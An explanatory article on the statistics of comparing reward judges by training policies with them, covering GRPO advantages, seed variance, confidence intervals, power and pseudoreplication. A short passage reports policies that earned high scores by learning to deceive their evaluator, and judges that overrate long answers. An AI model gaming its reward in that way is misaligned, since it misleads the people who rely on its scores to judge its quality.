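# Seed variance and statistical power when comparing reward judges through reinforcement learning runs

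## How judges are compared by training policies with them

A reward judge is a model that scores a language model's answers while that model is being trained. Some judges are reward models, which developers train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to output a single number for any new answer. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to grade answers. Either kind can supply the reward in reinforcement learning from feedback, the stage of training in which a language model, called the policy, generates answers and learns to produce more like those that score well.

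To find out which of two judges is better, a researcher can train one copy of the same policy with each judge and compare the results. This method is direct but takes a lot of compute. It is also statistically weak because even two training runs with the same judge produce different policies, so a gap between two trained policies may have nothing to do with the judges.

### What the judge does during training

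In each training step, the policy receives a prompt and samples several answers. The judge scores each answer, and the optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scored answers more likely and lower-scored ones less likely. In the next step, the adjusted policy samples new answers.

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older algorithm PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and uses that prediction as a baseline. GRPO drops the second network and uses the average score of the sampled group instead. If r stands for the judge's scores for all answers to one prompt, the "advantage" of answer i is

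Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std(r) is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread. A positive advantage means that the answer scored above its group's mean, a negative one that it scored below. Implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator, because a group with identical scores would otherwise cause a division by zero. Under GRPO's basic form every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update raises or lowers the tokens' probabilities accordingly, within a limit on how far one update can go and with a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

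If eight answers score 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, their mean is 5 and their standard deviation (dividing by eight) is 2. The answer that scored 9 gets an advantage of +2, the 7 gets +1, the two 5s get 0, the three 4s get −0.5 and the 2 gets −1.5.

The advantage therefore depends only on how an answer's score compares with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, a point that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses. Adding three points to all of a judge's scores leaves the advantages unchanged, and so does doubling them, apart from the effect of the small constant. Under GRPO, two judges train a policy differently only where they differ in the order or relative spacing of the scores within a group. If a judge gives all eight answers the same score, every advantage is zero and the judge contributes no training signal on that prompt. If six answers get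 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, the policy can learn to avoid the last two but gets no information about which of the six is best.

### Changing only the judge

In a controlled comparison, only the judge differs between the two policies. Both start from the same weights and train on the same prompts, with the same optimiser and settings, for the same number of steps. All runs with one judge form an arm. After training, a separate evaluator scores the policies on prompts they did not train on. The evaluator may be a benchmark, a panel of human raters or a stronger model.

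*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares judges in this way on medical and scientific questions. The policies were two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, trained using GRPO with eight answers per question. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria specific to that question, and the reward was a weighted share of the criteria that the answer met. In one set of comparisons, the arms used the same judge model and differed only in the form of the verdict. The judge marked each criterion true or false in one arm and gave a grade from 0 to 10 in the other. The same model with a different prompt therefore counts as a different judge. The evaluator was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that gave no rewards during training.

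Researchers compare judges by training policies with them because the judges' verdicts on some tasks are hard to check directly. A researcher can count a judge's errors on mathematics problems with known answers, but medical advice and essays have no answer key. To measure their judges' accuracy, Zhang and colleagues had to build reference verdicts from a majority vote of three stronger models, and that vote could itself be wrong.

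A judge's accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well it trains a policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, treat the judge's score as a proxy for an unknown true reward. They prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate judge can raise the true reward far more slowly than training with a very inaccurate one. Accuracy depends only on whether the judge ranks pairs of answers correctly, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart it scores the answers that the policy is likely to give. Training is therefore slow when a judge ranks those answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that better judgments did not always lead to better policies, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found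 that agreement scores did not accurately reflect their judges' effectiveness in training.

Comparing judges by training policies with them avoids having to check each judge's individual verdicts. A person or an automated evaluator still has to assess the trained policy's answers, but there are far fewer of them than in training. *DeepSeekMath* drew on about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each one it used, so a single pass through the whole set would require more than nine million scores. One of the medical test sets in Zhang and colleagues' study has 500 questions. An evaluator that is much too slow or expensive to provide the training reward can be practical at that scale.

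A controlled comparison trains each policy for a fixed number of steps, and its result may not hold for a different number. If a judge separates answers weakly and the policy trained with it improves slowly, that policy could be behind after 500 steps and still catch up by 2,000.

### The difference that the comparison estimates

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, set out the statistics for reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks, and their framework carries over to judges. They model the performance of a training method as a random variable. Each run draws one value from it, and the draw depends among other things on the seed, the number that starts the run's random generators. The effect of switching methods is the difference between the two means. For judges this becomes

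Δ = E(evaluator score after training with judge A) − E(evaluator score after training with judge B)

where E stands for the expected value, the average that the scores would approach over endless repeat runs. No one can observe Δ itself; a finite set of runs only gives an estimate of it. It also belongs to one starting model, one set of prompts, one budget and one evaluator. Razin and colleagues give a reason to take the starting model seriously here: the same judge can separate one model's likely answers well and another's hardly at all, so the better judge for the first model may be the worse one for the second.

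Some invented scores show what can go wrong with single runs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 | 63 | 66 | 63 |
| Judge B | 58 | 61 | 64 | 61 |

Suppose the two means equal the true expected scores, so judge A is better by 2 points. A researcher who does only one run per judge gets one of nine possible pairs of scores. In three of them (60 against 61, 60 against 64, and 63 against 64), judge B's policy scores higher. In the worst case, judge B appears better by 4 points, which is twice the true difference and in the wrong direction.

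Comparing judges by one training run each assumes that a second run with the same judge would give the same score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likens repeating a run to measuring the same object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. The spread between runs varies widely, from three GRPO runs with average scores within a point of each other in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) to a standard deviation of about 5 points in *What Broke & Why* (2026). Time is an obvious reason to skip repeat runs, since a single full-length run in Liu and colleagues' study took around 120 hours.

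### The statistical terms, with numbers

The standard deviation measures how far individual runs typically fall from their arm's mean. In the invented example, it is 3 points for each judge (calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs minus one, as is standard for arms this small). More runs give a more precise estimate of the standard deviation but do not make it smaller, because it is a property of the training procedure.

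The standard error describes how far an arm's mean is likely to lie from the true expected score. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 3/√3, or about 1.7 points, so it shrinks with more runs. Readers can easily confuse the two when a table prints only a "±". Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, gives a medical example in which blood sugar readings from 36 people have a standard deviation of 30 and a standard error of 5. He observes that many authors report the smaller figure to make their data look less variable.

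A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range of plausible values. With three runs per arm, the usual 95% interval for the difference between judges A and B goes from −4.8 to +8.8 points. The estimate is 2 points, but the data are also compatible with judge B being clearly better. If researchers computed such intervals in many valid studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that this misreading is widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

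A false positive is a test result that indicates a difference where none exists. Most researchers accept a rate of 5%, so if twenty teams each compared a judge with an exact copy of itself, one team on average would find a significant difference. Colas and colleagues got a false positive when they compared two sets of five runs of the same code, with the same settings, on a simulated running task. The p-value was 0.031, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise about 3% of the time without any true difference, which is below the usual 5% threshold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had earlier split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five and obtained a p-value of 0.0016. These are old results from control tasks, and they provide little evidence of how much language-model runs vary, but false positives can arise there in the same way.

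Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. With a true difference of 2 points, a standard deviation of 3 points and three runs per judge, power is only about 10%. A "no significant difference" result from such a design is therefore very weak evidence that two judges are equally good.

### An evaluator independent of both judges

All of these quantities describe the evaluator's score. They reflect policy quality only if the evaluator measures it, and repeat runs cannot show whether it does.

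Suppose that judges A and B train equally good policies, but judge A overrates long answers, so its policies learn to write longer ones. If the evaluator also overrates length, it might give these policies 4 undeserved points. With three runs per arm and the same spread as before, the 95% interval would go from about −2.8 to +10.8, and a cautious researcher would draw no conclusion. With a hundred runs per arm, it would go from about 3.2 to 4.8, and the researcher would be confident of an advantage that does not exist, because extra runs average away the noise but not the evaluator's error. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, and that a small p-value does not show which assumption failed.

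An evaluator's errors bias the comparison when they favour the policies trained with one judge. An evaluator that marks all policies down by 5 points leaves the difference between the arms unchanged. Errors that favour one judge's policies most likely arise because the evaluator is related to that judge. The evaluator should therefore not be one of the judges under comparison, should not have labelled the data on which either judge trained, and preferably should not come from the same model family as either.

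Zhang and colleagues' study meets the first condition and part of the last. Their evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B, is from the same family as one of their two judge models, GPT-OSS-20B, but not the other, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. This is probably a minor problem when comparing true-or-false verdicts with grades, because GPT-OSS-20B gives both and any family preference would affect both arms. It would be much more serious for a claim that GPT-OSS-20B trains better policies than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct does.

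An evaluator related to both judges can also mislead the comparison. One policy may score higher partly because it learned faster to exploit a weakness the evaluator shares with the judges, even if it is not the better policy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the evaluator had also labelled the judges' training data, and some policies earned their high scores by learning to deceive it. Using human raters or a strong model from an unrelated family reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because they can share the judges' bias toward long or confident-sounding answers.

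## Why repeat runs with the same judge differ, and by how much

Runs with the same judge differ because each run draws different random numbers and, to a lesser extent, because of the hardware. Most of these differences are tiny at first, but reinforcement learning can enlarge them because the policy generates its own training data.

### What changes from one run to the next

Some randomness enters before the first training step. Many researchers freeze a model's original weights and train small added matrices, called adapters. In LoRA, the most common form, one matrix of each pair starts with random values and the other with zeros. The zeros mean the adapter has no effect at first, but the random values influence the direction of the first updates. In PPO, the network that predicts reward usually gets a value head, a new output layer with random weights, so its first predictions are partly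 arbitrary. GRPO has no value head.

The next source of variation is the training data and their order. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters to click on the right element of a screenshot, and repeated their best GRPO configuration with three seeds. All three runs started from byte-identical weights. The seed determined which 8,000 of about 45,000 prompts the run used, their order, and which answers the policy sampled. Two random selections of that size have only about 1,400 prompts in common, so the three runs trained on largely different data.

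Sampling answers adds randomness at every step, because the policy draws each token from a probability distribution and so can answer the same prompt differently each time. Li Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt at a temperature of 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent than they would be under the model's own probabilities.

The judge can add randomness too. A reward model that outputs a single number gives the same answer the same score each time, apart from rounding. A prompted language model often writes reasoning before its verdict. If it samples that reasoning, it may accept an answer once and reject it the next time. Always choosing the most probable token removes most of this variation.

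The remaining source of variation is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the total. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in training, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256 again, however many times it is repeated, but adding two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. Training software does many of its sums in a more precise format, which makes the errors far smaller, but graphics processors split long sums into parts and do not always combine them in the same order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

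Fixing the seed does not control these errors or the timing of the machines. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used an asynchronous system to train models to write programs. Some processors generate answers while others update the policy, so small delays can change which answers go into which update.

How much the hardware contributes is unclear. Li Chen and colleagues evaluated one finished policy three times on different processors of the same type, always taking the most probable token, and the policy got exactly 278 of 510 tasks right each time. This suggests that hardware matters little for short answers such as a click position, but it is weaker evidence for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. They attribute all the variation between their three training runs to the seed, but they cannot rule out hardware effects because each run used a different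 seed. Separating the two would take repeat runs with the same seed.

### How training enlarges early differences

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current policy generates the answers for the next update. If the policies in two runs differ slightly, the runs also get slightly different training data, which change the policies further. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this feedback because the model learns from a fixed set of texts. Two runs may see the texts in a different order, but a small difference in weights after one step does not change which texts the next step uses.

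Suppose a policy uses a better method in 5% of its answers to some kind of problem, and each group has eight answers. The chance that at least one answer in a group uses the better method is 34%. In one run, a single answer in the first group uses it and scores 1, while the other seven score 0. That answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4, so the update makes the method more common. If its share rises to 8%, the chance that it appears in the next group is 49%. In another run, no answer in the first group uses the method, and the chance for the next group is still 34%. The policy in the second run will probably learn the method later, perhaps too late to catch up before training ends.

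Chance differences that arise early in training can grow only so far, since both runs follow the same reward, which pulls them toward similar answers. Zheng and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model with three seeds for each of three rewards. The pass rates of runs with the same reward stayed close together over thousands of training steps. Early differences can therefore grow without making the final scores very different.

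### How GRPO enlarges small changes in the judge's scores

GRPO also enlarges noise in another way, which matters particularly when the reward comes from a judge. Suppose a judge checks each answer against five equally weighted criteria, and each of the four answers in a group meets three of them. All four score 0.6, so the group contributes no update.

Now suppose that the judge changes its mind about one criterion for one answer, for no reason other than its own sampling. The scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.65 and their standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.087, so the advantages are

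(0.8 − 0.65) / 0.087 ≈ +1.73 and (0.6 − 0.65) / 0.087 ≈ −0.58

The policy now learns to favour an answer that is no better than the other three.

A much smaller accidental change would have had the same effect. If the one score had risen only to 0.61, the mean would be 0.6025 and the standard deviation 0.0043, and the advantages would again be +1.73 and −0.58. In general, if one of four equal scores changes by d, its distance from the mean is 3d/4 and the standard deviation is √3·d/4. Dividing the first by the second gives √3, or about 1.73, whatever the size of d. Only the small constant added to the standard deviation makes the advantage depend on d. With a constant of 0.0001, a change of 0.01 still gives an advantage of 1.69, while a change of 0.0001 gives 0.52.

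The same noise has little effect when the scores in a group clearly differ. With scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, raising the top score by 0.01 moves no advantage by more than about 0.02. Judge noise therefore matters most on prompts where the judge scores the answers almost equally. A reward model's scores are rarely exactly equal, so it can also produce full-sized advantages from meaningless differences. But it would favour the same answer every time, so its errors can push all runs in the same direction. A sampling judge's errors partly average out within a run and make the runs differ from one another.

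GRPO normalises noise-free rewards in the same way. Li Chen and colleagues use a formula that rewards clicks near the centre of the target more than clicks near its edge, although their evaluation counts any click inside the target as correct. They chose it partly so that scores would still differ within a group of mostly correct clicks. GRPO then rescales these differences to a standard size, however small they are.

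Some algorithms avoid this step. Zheng and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation. In the example above, the answer that rose to 0.8 would get +0.15 and the one that rose to 0.61 only +0.0075, so the effect of an accident is proportional to its size. There is little evidence on whether this makes the final policies of repeat runs more alike. In *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had standard deviations of 1.4, 0.4 and 0.7 points on three benchmarks, and three Dr. GRPO runs had 1.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The Dr. GRPO runs varied less, as expected, but three runs are too few to establish such small differences, and the two algorithms differ in more than this step.

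### Measured spreads

Several recent studies repeated GRPO or a close variant three times and published the spread in their results. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version, Cue-GRPO, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO to shorten a model's reasoning and tests it on four mathematics benchmarks. *Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) trains a voice assistant that starts working on a request while the user is still speaking.

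The table gives standard deviations in percentage points, calculated from individual scores for *When Correct Solutions Repeat* and from the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring runs for Li Chen and colleagues. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of single answers. Pass@256 is the share of problems for which at least one of 256 answers is correct.

| Study | Model and task | Training | Runs per arm | Standard deviation |
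|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B, clicking on screen elements | GRPO | 3 | 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the test |
| *Momentum for Reasoning* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | GRPO | 3 | AIME 1.4; MATH-500 0.4; OlympiadBench 0.7 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | GRPO | 3 | pass@1 0.6; pass@256 2.3 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Cue-GRPO | 3 | pass@1 0.2; pass@256 3.2 |
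| Zheng and colleagues | 32B model, programming | Dr. GRPO | 3 | pass@1 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B model, programming | Dr. GRPO | 3 | pass@1 about 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen-0.6B, mathematics | GRPO for shorter reasoning | 3 | AIME 2.0; MATH 1.7; AMC 1.8; Olympiad 1.0; average 0.9 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen-4B, mathematics | GRPO for shorter reasoning | 3 | AIME 5.1; MATH 1.0; AMC 3.2; Olympiad 1.9; average 0.2 |
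| Li and Shi | Qwen3-8B, voice assistant | GRPO | 3 | all tasks 5; multi-hop questions 6; multiple choice 12 |

These figures only roughly indicate how much repeat runs would differ in a comparison of judges. A program can check the outcome of every task, so the spreads do not include variation from a judge's own sampling. Most of the studies compared training algorithms or repeated a single recipe. Only Zheng and colleagues varied the reward between arms, by changing which unit tests a program had to pass. The spread could easily be larger in a comparison of judges on essays or medical advice, and it could be smaller if changing the seed leaves the prompts unchanged.

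Model size does not predict the spread well. Some of the smallest values in the table come from a 2-billion-parameter model, and the largest come from an 8-billion-parameter model. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the larger model varied less, but it also started from a different checkpoint.

What the evaluator measures matters at least as much. In Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs, the arm with the strictest reward, which required a program to pass every test, had an average pass rate of 61.6% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On the hard problems, the same runs produced wrong or crashing programs 49.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. A second arm, trained only on tests with small inputs, had a pass rate of 61.7%, but its programs ran out of time or memory on 17.3% of the hard problems (standard deviation 1.3 points), against 8.7%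 (standard deviation 0.9 points) for the strict arm. The two rewards produced different policies, and the difference would not have been visible from the pass rate alone.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* shows most clearly how a single run can mislead. With seed 42, which the main experiment used, Cue-GRPO led ordinary GRPO at pass@1 by 8.6% to 7.6%. It trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with the other two seeds, so its average lead was only 0.13 points. At pass@256, Cue-GRPO led with every seed, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, and seed 42 again gave the largest lead. Li and Shi's best run scored 80% on their full set of tasks, 7 points above the average of their three runs, so they reported the average.

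### Training variation and evaluation noise

The spread of final scores has two components. The policies themselves differ, and the evaluator measures each of them with some error. If the two are independent, their squared standard deviations add up:

(observed spread)² = (training variation)² + (evaluation noise)²

The studies above differ on whether training variation or evaluation noise is larger. Li and Shi evaluated three fixed models five times each on their 200 tasks, sampling new answers each time. The standard deviation of the main score was 1.2 to 2.6 points, compared with 5 points between their GRPO runs. Even 2.6 points of evaluation noise would account for only about a quarter of the variance between GRPO runs, leaving a standard deviation of about 4.3 points from training. This estimate assumes that evaluation noise is similar for the GRPO policies and the fixed models, which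 came from earlier stages of the project.

In Zeng and colleagues' results for the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME, evaluation noise could explain all of the spread between runs. The test has 30 problems, and the published scores move in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests one graded answer per problem. The standard deviation of 5.1 points matches three runs that solved 9, 10 and 12 problems. A single policy that always solves ten of the problems, never solves another ten and has an even chance on each of the rest would show a standard deviation of 5.3 points over repeated evaluations, so a spread of 5.1 is no evidence that the runs produced different policies.

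The two results are compatible because evaluation noise depends on the number of problems and the number of answers to each. If a policy solves problem i with probability pᵢ, and the evaluator grades k answers to each of N problems, the noise from sampling is

(1/N) · √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / k )

Grading 16 answers to each problem instead of one divides the sampling noise by four, which would reduce the 5.3 points in the example to 1.3. *Momentum for Reasoning* probably graded several answers to each problem, because its spread of 1.4 points on AIME is smaller than the 1.9 points that single answers would give if one run solved just one more problem than the other two. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* sampled 256 answers to each problem. If its test also has 30 problems, sampling noise at pass@1 is at most 0.3 points, about half of the observed 0.6, and most of the variance comes from training.

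Li Chen and colleagues removed sampling noise by always taking the policy's most probable answer, and concluded that training was the only remaining source of variance. This is true of repeat evaluations on the same tasks, but it doesn't mean that every difference between runs is a difference in skill. On OSWorld-G, one of their tests, the best and worst runs differed by 0.4 points, or 2 of 510 tasks. Two equally skilled policies with slightly different weights will get different results on a few borderline tasks, and repeating the evaluation will reproduce those differences. Another set of 510 tasks might well rank the runs differently.

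Knowing whether evaluation noise or training variation is larger is useful because reducing them takes very different amounts of compute. Grading more answers reduces evaluation noise without more training. Training variation averages out only over more runs, and one full run of Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model on written reasoning took 256 processors about 44 hours.

### How poorly three runs measure the spread

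Every standard deviation in the table comes from three runs, and such estimates are very imprecise. If scores follow a normal distribution with true standard deviation σ, and n runs have an observed standard deviation s, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a known distribution, the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% confidence interval for σ:

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
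|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × s | 6.3 × s |
| 5 | 0.60 × s | 2.9 × s |
| 10 | 0.69 × s | 1.8 × s |
| 20 | 0.76 × s | 1.5 × s |

The interval is 2.6 to 31 points for Li and Shi's 5 points, and 0.1 to 1.3 points for the 0.2 points of Zheng and colleagues' strictest arm. The estimate from three runs also falls below the true value 63% of the time, so a researcher who plans a comparison around a small published spread will often do too few runs.

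The average score for Zeng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, although the four benchmarks behind it have standard deviations of 1.0 to 5.1. If the benchmarks varied independently, their simple average would have a standard deviation of about 1.6. Runs that do well on one benchmark may tend to do badly on another, but it seems more likely that the ups and downs of these three runs happened to cancel out. The smaller model's average had a larger standard deviation (0.9), close to the 0.8 that independence would predict, even though its standard deviations were smaller on three of the four benchmarks.

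The choice of formula also affects the reported standard deviation. The best of Li and Shi's three runs was 7 points above the average on all tasks and 8 points above on multi-hop questions. The usual formula, which divides by the number of runs minus one, would give standard deviations of at least 6.1 and 6.9 points. The published values of 5 and 6 suggest that Li and Shi divided by three, although rounding could also explain the gap. With three runs, the usual formula gives values 22% higher than dividing by three does.

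Differences in spread between two arms are even harder to establish. At pass@1 in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, ordinary GRPO has a standard deviation 2.7 times that of Cue-GRPO, but this is weak evidence that Cue-GRPO is more stable. If both arms had the same true spread and normally distributed scores, three runs of each would produce a ratio at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 24% of the time. At pass@256, Cue-GRPO varies more. Zheng and colleagues found standard deviations of 3.3 and 0.7 points for wrong or crashing programs in two of their arms, and even a ratio that large, almost five, would come up by chance about 9% of the time.

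Researchers can pool the arms if they have good reason to think the arms share the same true spread. Pooling three arms of three runs each provides six degrees of freedom instead of two, which narrows the interval from 0.52–6.3 times the estimate to 0.64–2.2 times. But judges may well differ in how consistently they train a policy. A judge that often changes its verdicts could produce more varied policies than a steady one, and pooling would then understate the spread of its arm and overstate the spread of the steady judge's arm.

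## What has to be repeated: runs, judges, starting models or test prompts

Repeat runs show how much a policy's final score depends on the seed, but other chance factors can also affect a comparison of judges. The judge may be one of many that the same procedure could have produced. The starting model is also one of many, and the test prompts are a small sample of what users might ask. Which of these researchers have to repeat depends on the claim they want to make.

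"Judge A trains a better policy than judge B from this starting model" is a claim about two frozen judges, meaning two fixed sets of weights or two fixed prompts to a fixed model. Testing it requires several runs with each judge and enough test prompts. That is sufficient for a company choosing between two downloadable reward models for its own language model.

The claim that recipe A produces better judges than recipe B compares training procedures, such as training reward models for two epochs instead of one. Because chance also affects the training of a judge, testing this claim requires several judges from each recipe and at least one policy run with each judge. Testing whether judge A is better in general requires several starting models and several sets of prompts.

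*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) made the same distinction for BERT, an early language model. Thousands of papers had reported on BERT's performance, mostly using a few published checkpoints, so it was unclear whether their conclusions applied to the training procedure or only to those sets of weights. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new copies with different initial weights and data orders. The original BERT scored within the range of the copies on most tasks, but it beat all 25 on one task and trailed them on another. Small differences in the training setup may partly explain these two exceptions.

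What a recipe claim covers also depends on what varies between the judges. If only their seeds differ, the claim covers only one set of preference data. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends drawing a new random sample of the training data for each system if the claim is meant to cover other data of the same kind, and otherwise naming the training set in the claim. Recipe claims can also be about prompted judges. For example, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of true-or-false verdicts with grades becomes a recipe claim when someone applies it to other wordings of the two prompts.

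### The variance of an arm's mean

Suppose that a researcher makes k judges with one recipe, trains n policies with each judge, and tests every policy on its own fresh sample of m prompts. The variance of the arm's mean score, which is the square of its standard error, is

σ²(judge)/k + σ²(run)/(kn) + σ²(item)/(knm)

Here σ(judge) is the spread between judges in the expected score of their policies, σ(run) is the spread between runs with the same judge after removing evaluation noise, and σ(item) is the spread in a policy's scores across individual prompts. Adding a judge, with its own n runs, reduces all three terms. Adding runs with the same judges reduces only the last two, and adding prompts reduces only the last. If the claim is about one frozen judge, k is 1 and the first term drops out because the claim doesn't extend to other judges.

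In this example, σ(judge) is 2 points and σ(run) is 3 points. Both values are invented, though the σ(run) value is within the range of measured run spreads. The evaluator scores each right answer 100 points and each wrong answer 0, and the policies are right about half the time, so σ(item) is 50 points. The table shows the standard error of one arm's mean, in points.

| Design | Frozen judge, 500 prompts | Recipe, 500 prompts | Recipe, 50 prompts |
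|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 3 runs | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 judge, 4 runs | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 1 judge, 3 runs, twice as many prompts | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 judges, 1 run each | – | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 judges, 1 run each | – | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 judge, 100 runs | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

When evaluating one frozen judge, adding a fourth run helps slightly more than doubling the test set from 500 prompts to 1,000. When evaluating the recipe for making judges, the best use of a fourth run is to train a policy with a new judge. Four judges with one run each are almost as informative about the recipe as a hundred runs with a single judge, because repeating runs with the same judge does not reduce the variance due to the judge itself. With only 50 prompts, evaluation noise is the largest source of variance, and doubling the test set is the best of the options that require few resources.

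New judges cost something as well. If a judge costs c(judge) and a run costs c(run), the most precise design for a given budget has about

n = √( c(judge)/c(run) × (σ²(run) + σ²(item)/m) / σ²(judge) )

runs per judge. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, give realistic costs. They needed 64 processor-hours per epoch to train a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and 768 processor-hours (two days on 16 processors) for each PPO run. With these costs, 500 prompts and the spreads above, n comes to 0.5, which in practice means one run per judge. A second run per judge would be worth its price only if σ(judge) were below about 0.8 points. With one run per judge, a researcher can't tell whether the scores vary because of the judges or because of the runs, but doesn't need to know this to compare recipes, since the spread of the scores includes both.

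### When all runs share the same test prompts

Most researchers test every policy on the same m prompts. The formula then changes, because a set of prompts that happens to be easy raises the scores of all policies together, and more runs do not average this out. To see what remains, divide σ²(item) into three parts. The part σ²(common) comes from prompts being easier or harder for every policy. The part σ²(arm) comes from prompts that suit all the policies of one arm better than those of the other. The rest, σ²(rest), comes from single runs and sampled answers. The variance of an arm's mean becomes

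σ²(judge)/k + σ²(run)/(kn) + (σ²(common) + σ²(arm))/m + σ²(rest)/(knm)

Sharing prompts makes each arm's mean less certain but usually makes the difference between the arms more certain. The common difficulty raises or lowers both arms equally and cancels in the subtraction:

variance of the difference = 2 × ( σ²(judge)/k + σ²(run)/(kn) + σ²(arm)/m + σ²(rest)/(knm) )

Suppose the item variance of 2,500 consists of 1,500 for common difficulty, 200 for the arm and 800 for the rest. With one judge per recipe, three runs each and 500 shared prompts, the standard error of one arm's mean rises from 2.9 to 3.3 points, and the standard error of the difference falls from 4.2 to 4.0. Adding runs cannot reduce the σ²(arm)/m term, so testing whether the result holds for other prompts still requires more prompts. If the claim covers only these 500 prompts, the terms divided only by m drop out.

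An experiment in *SD-Search* (2026) indicates the size of σ²(rest). It retrained three models that answer questions using search, with five seeds for each. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.6 to 1.0 points on three tests with more than 3,000 questions each, but 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125. All seeds faced the same questions, so common difficulty did not contribute to these spreads. If the training variation was equally large on all four tests, σ²(rest) was about 700. This figure is rough because the tests also differ in content.

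### Three runs are not 1,500 observations

Three runs tested on 500 prompts each produce 1,500 graded answers. The 500 answers from one run are all affected by the same chance variation in training, so treating all 1,500 as independent gives a standard error that is too small (50/√1,500, or 1.3 points). For a frozen judge with the spreads above and fresh prompts for every run, the correct standard error is 2.2 points, equivalent to about 540 independent answers. For the recipe it is 2.9 points, equivalent to about 290.

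Statisticians call this error false replication, or pseudoreplication. If two frozen judges are equally good, a test at the 5% level that treats every answer as independent will give a false positive in about 24% of comparisons. For two equally good recipes with one judge each, the rate is about 39%. Adding prompts makes the error worse, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the true one barely changes. With 5,000 prompts per run, the false positive rate for frozen judges rises to about 65%. In real training runs reported in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, changing only the seed produced variation about twice as large as the usual error bar, which covers only the sampling of test questions.

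*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that a significant result within one run can be misleading about a reward's effect. It trained policies with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. It measured a "dependence gap", which compares each policy's behaviour with perturbed controls. The three accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the three faithfulness runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Every result was statistically significant against the run's own controls, including accuracy results with opposite signs. The tests were a correct way to check whether each policy had the effect, but not whether the reward produces it. The accuracy runs differed from one another by up to 0.18, more than three times the difference between the two rewards' averages (0.056).

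The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to a single score and compare the scores. The sample size is then the number of runs if each arm has one frozen judge, or the number of judges if each recipe has several. A more elaborate analysis can keep the individual answers if it accounts for their grouping. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which studies models of long-term records of people, states that its unit is the participant, not the seed. To calculate intervals, it resamples its data, keeping each participant's observations together and also redrawing the five training seeds, so that the intervals include variation across both participants and seeds.

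### How much judges from one recipe differ

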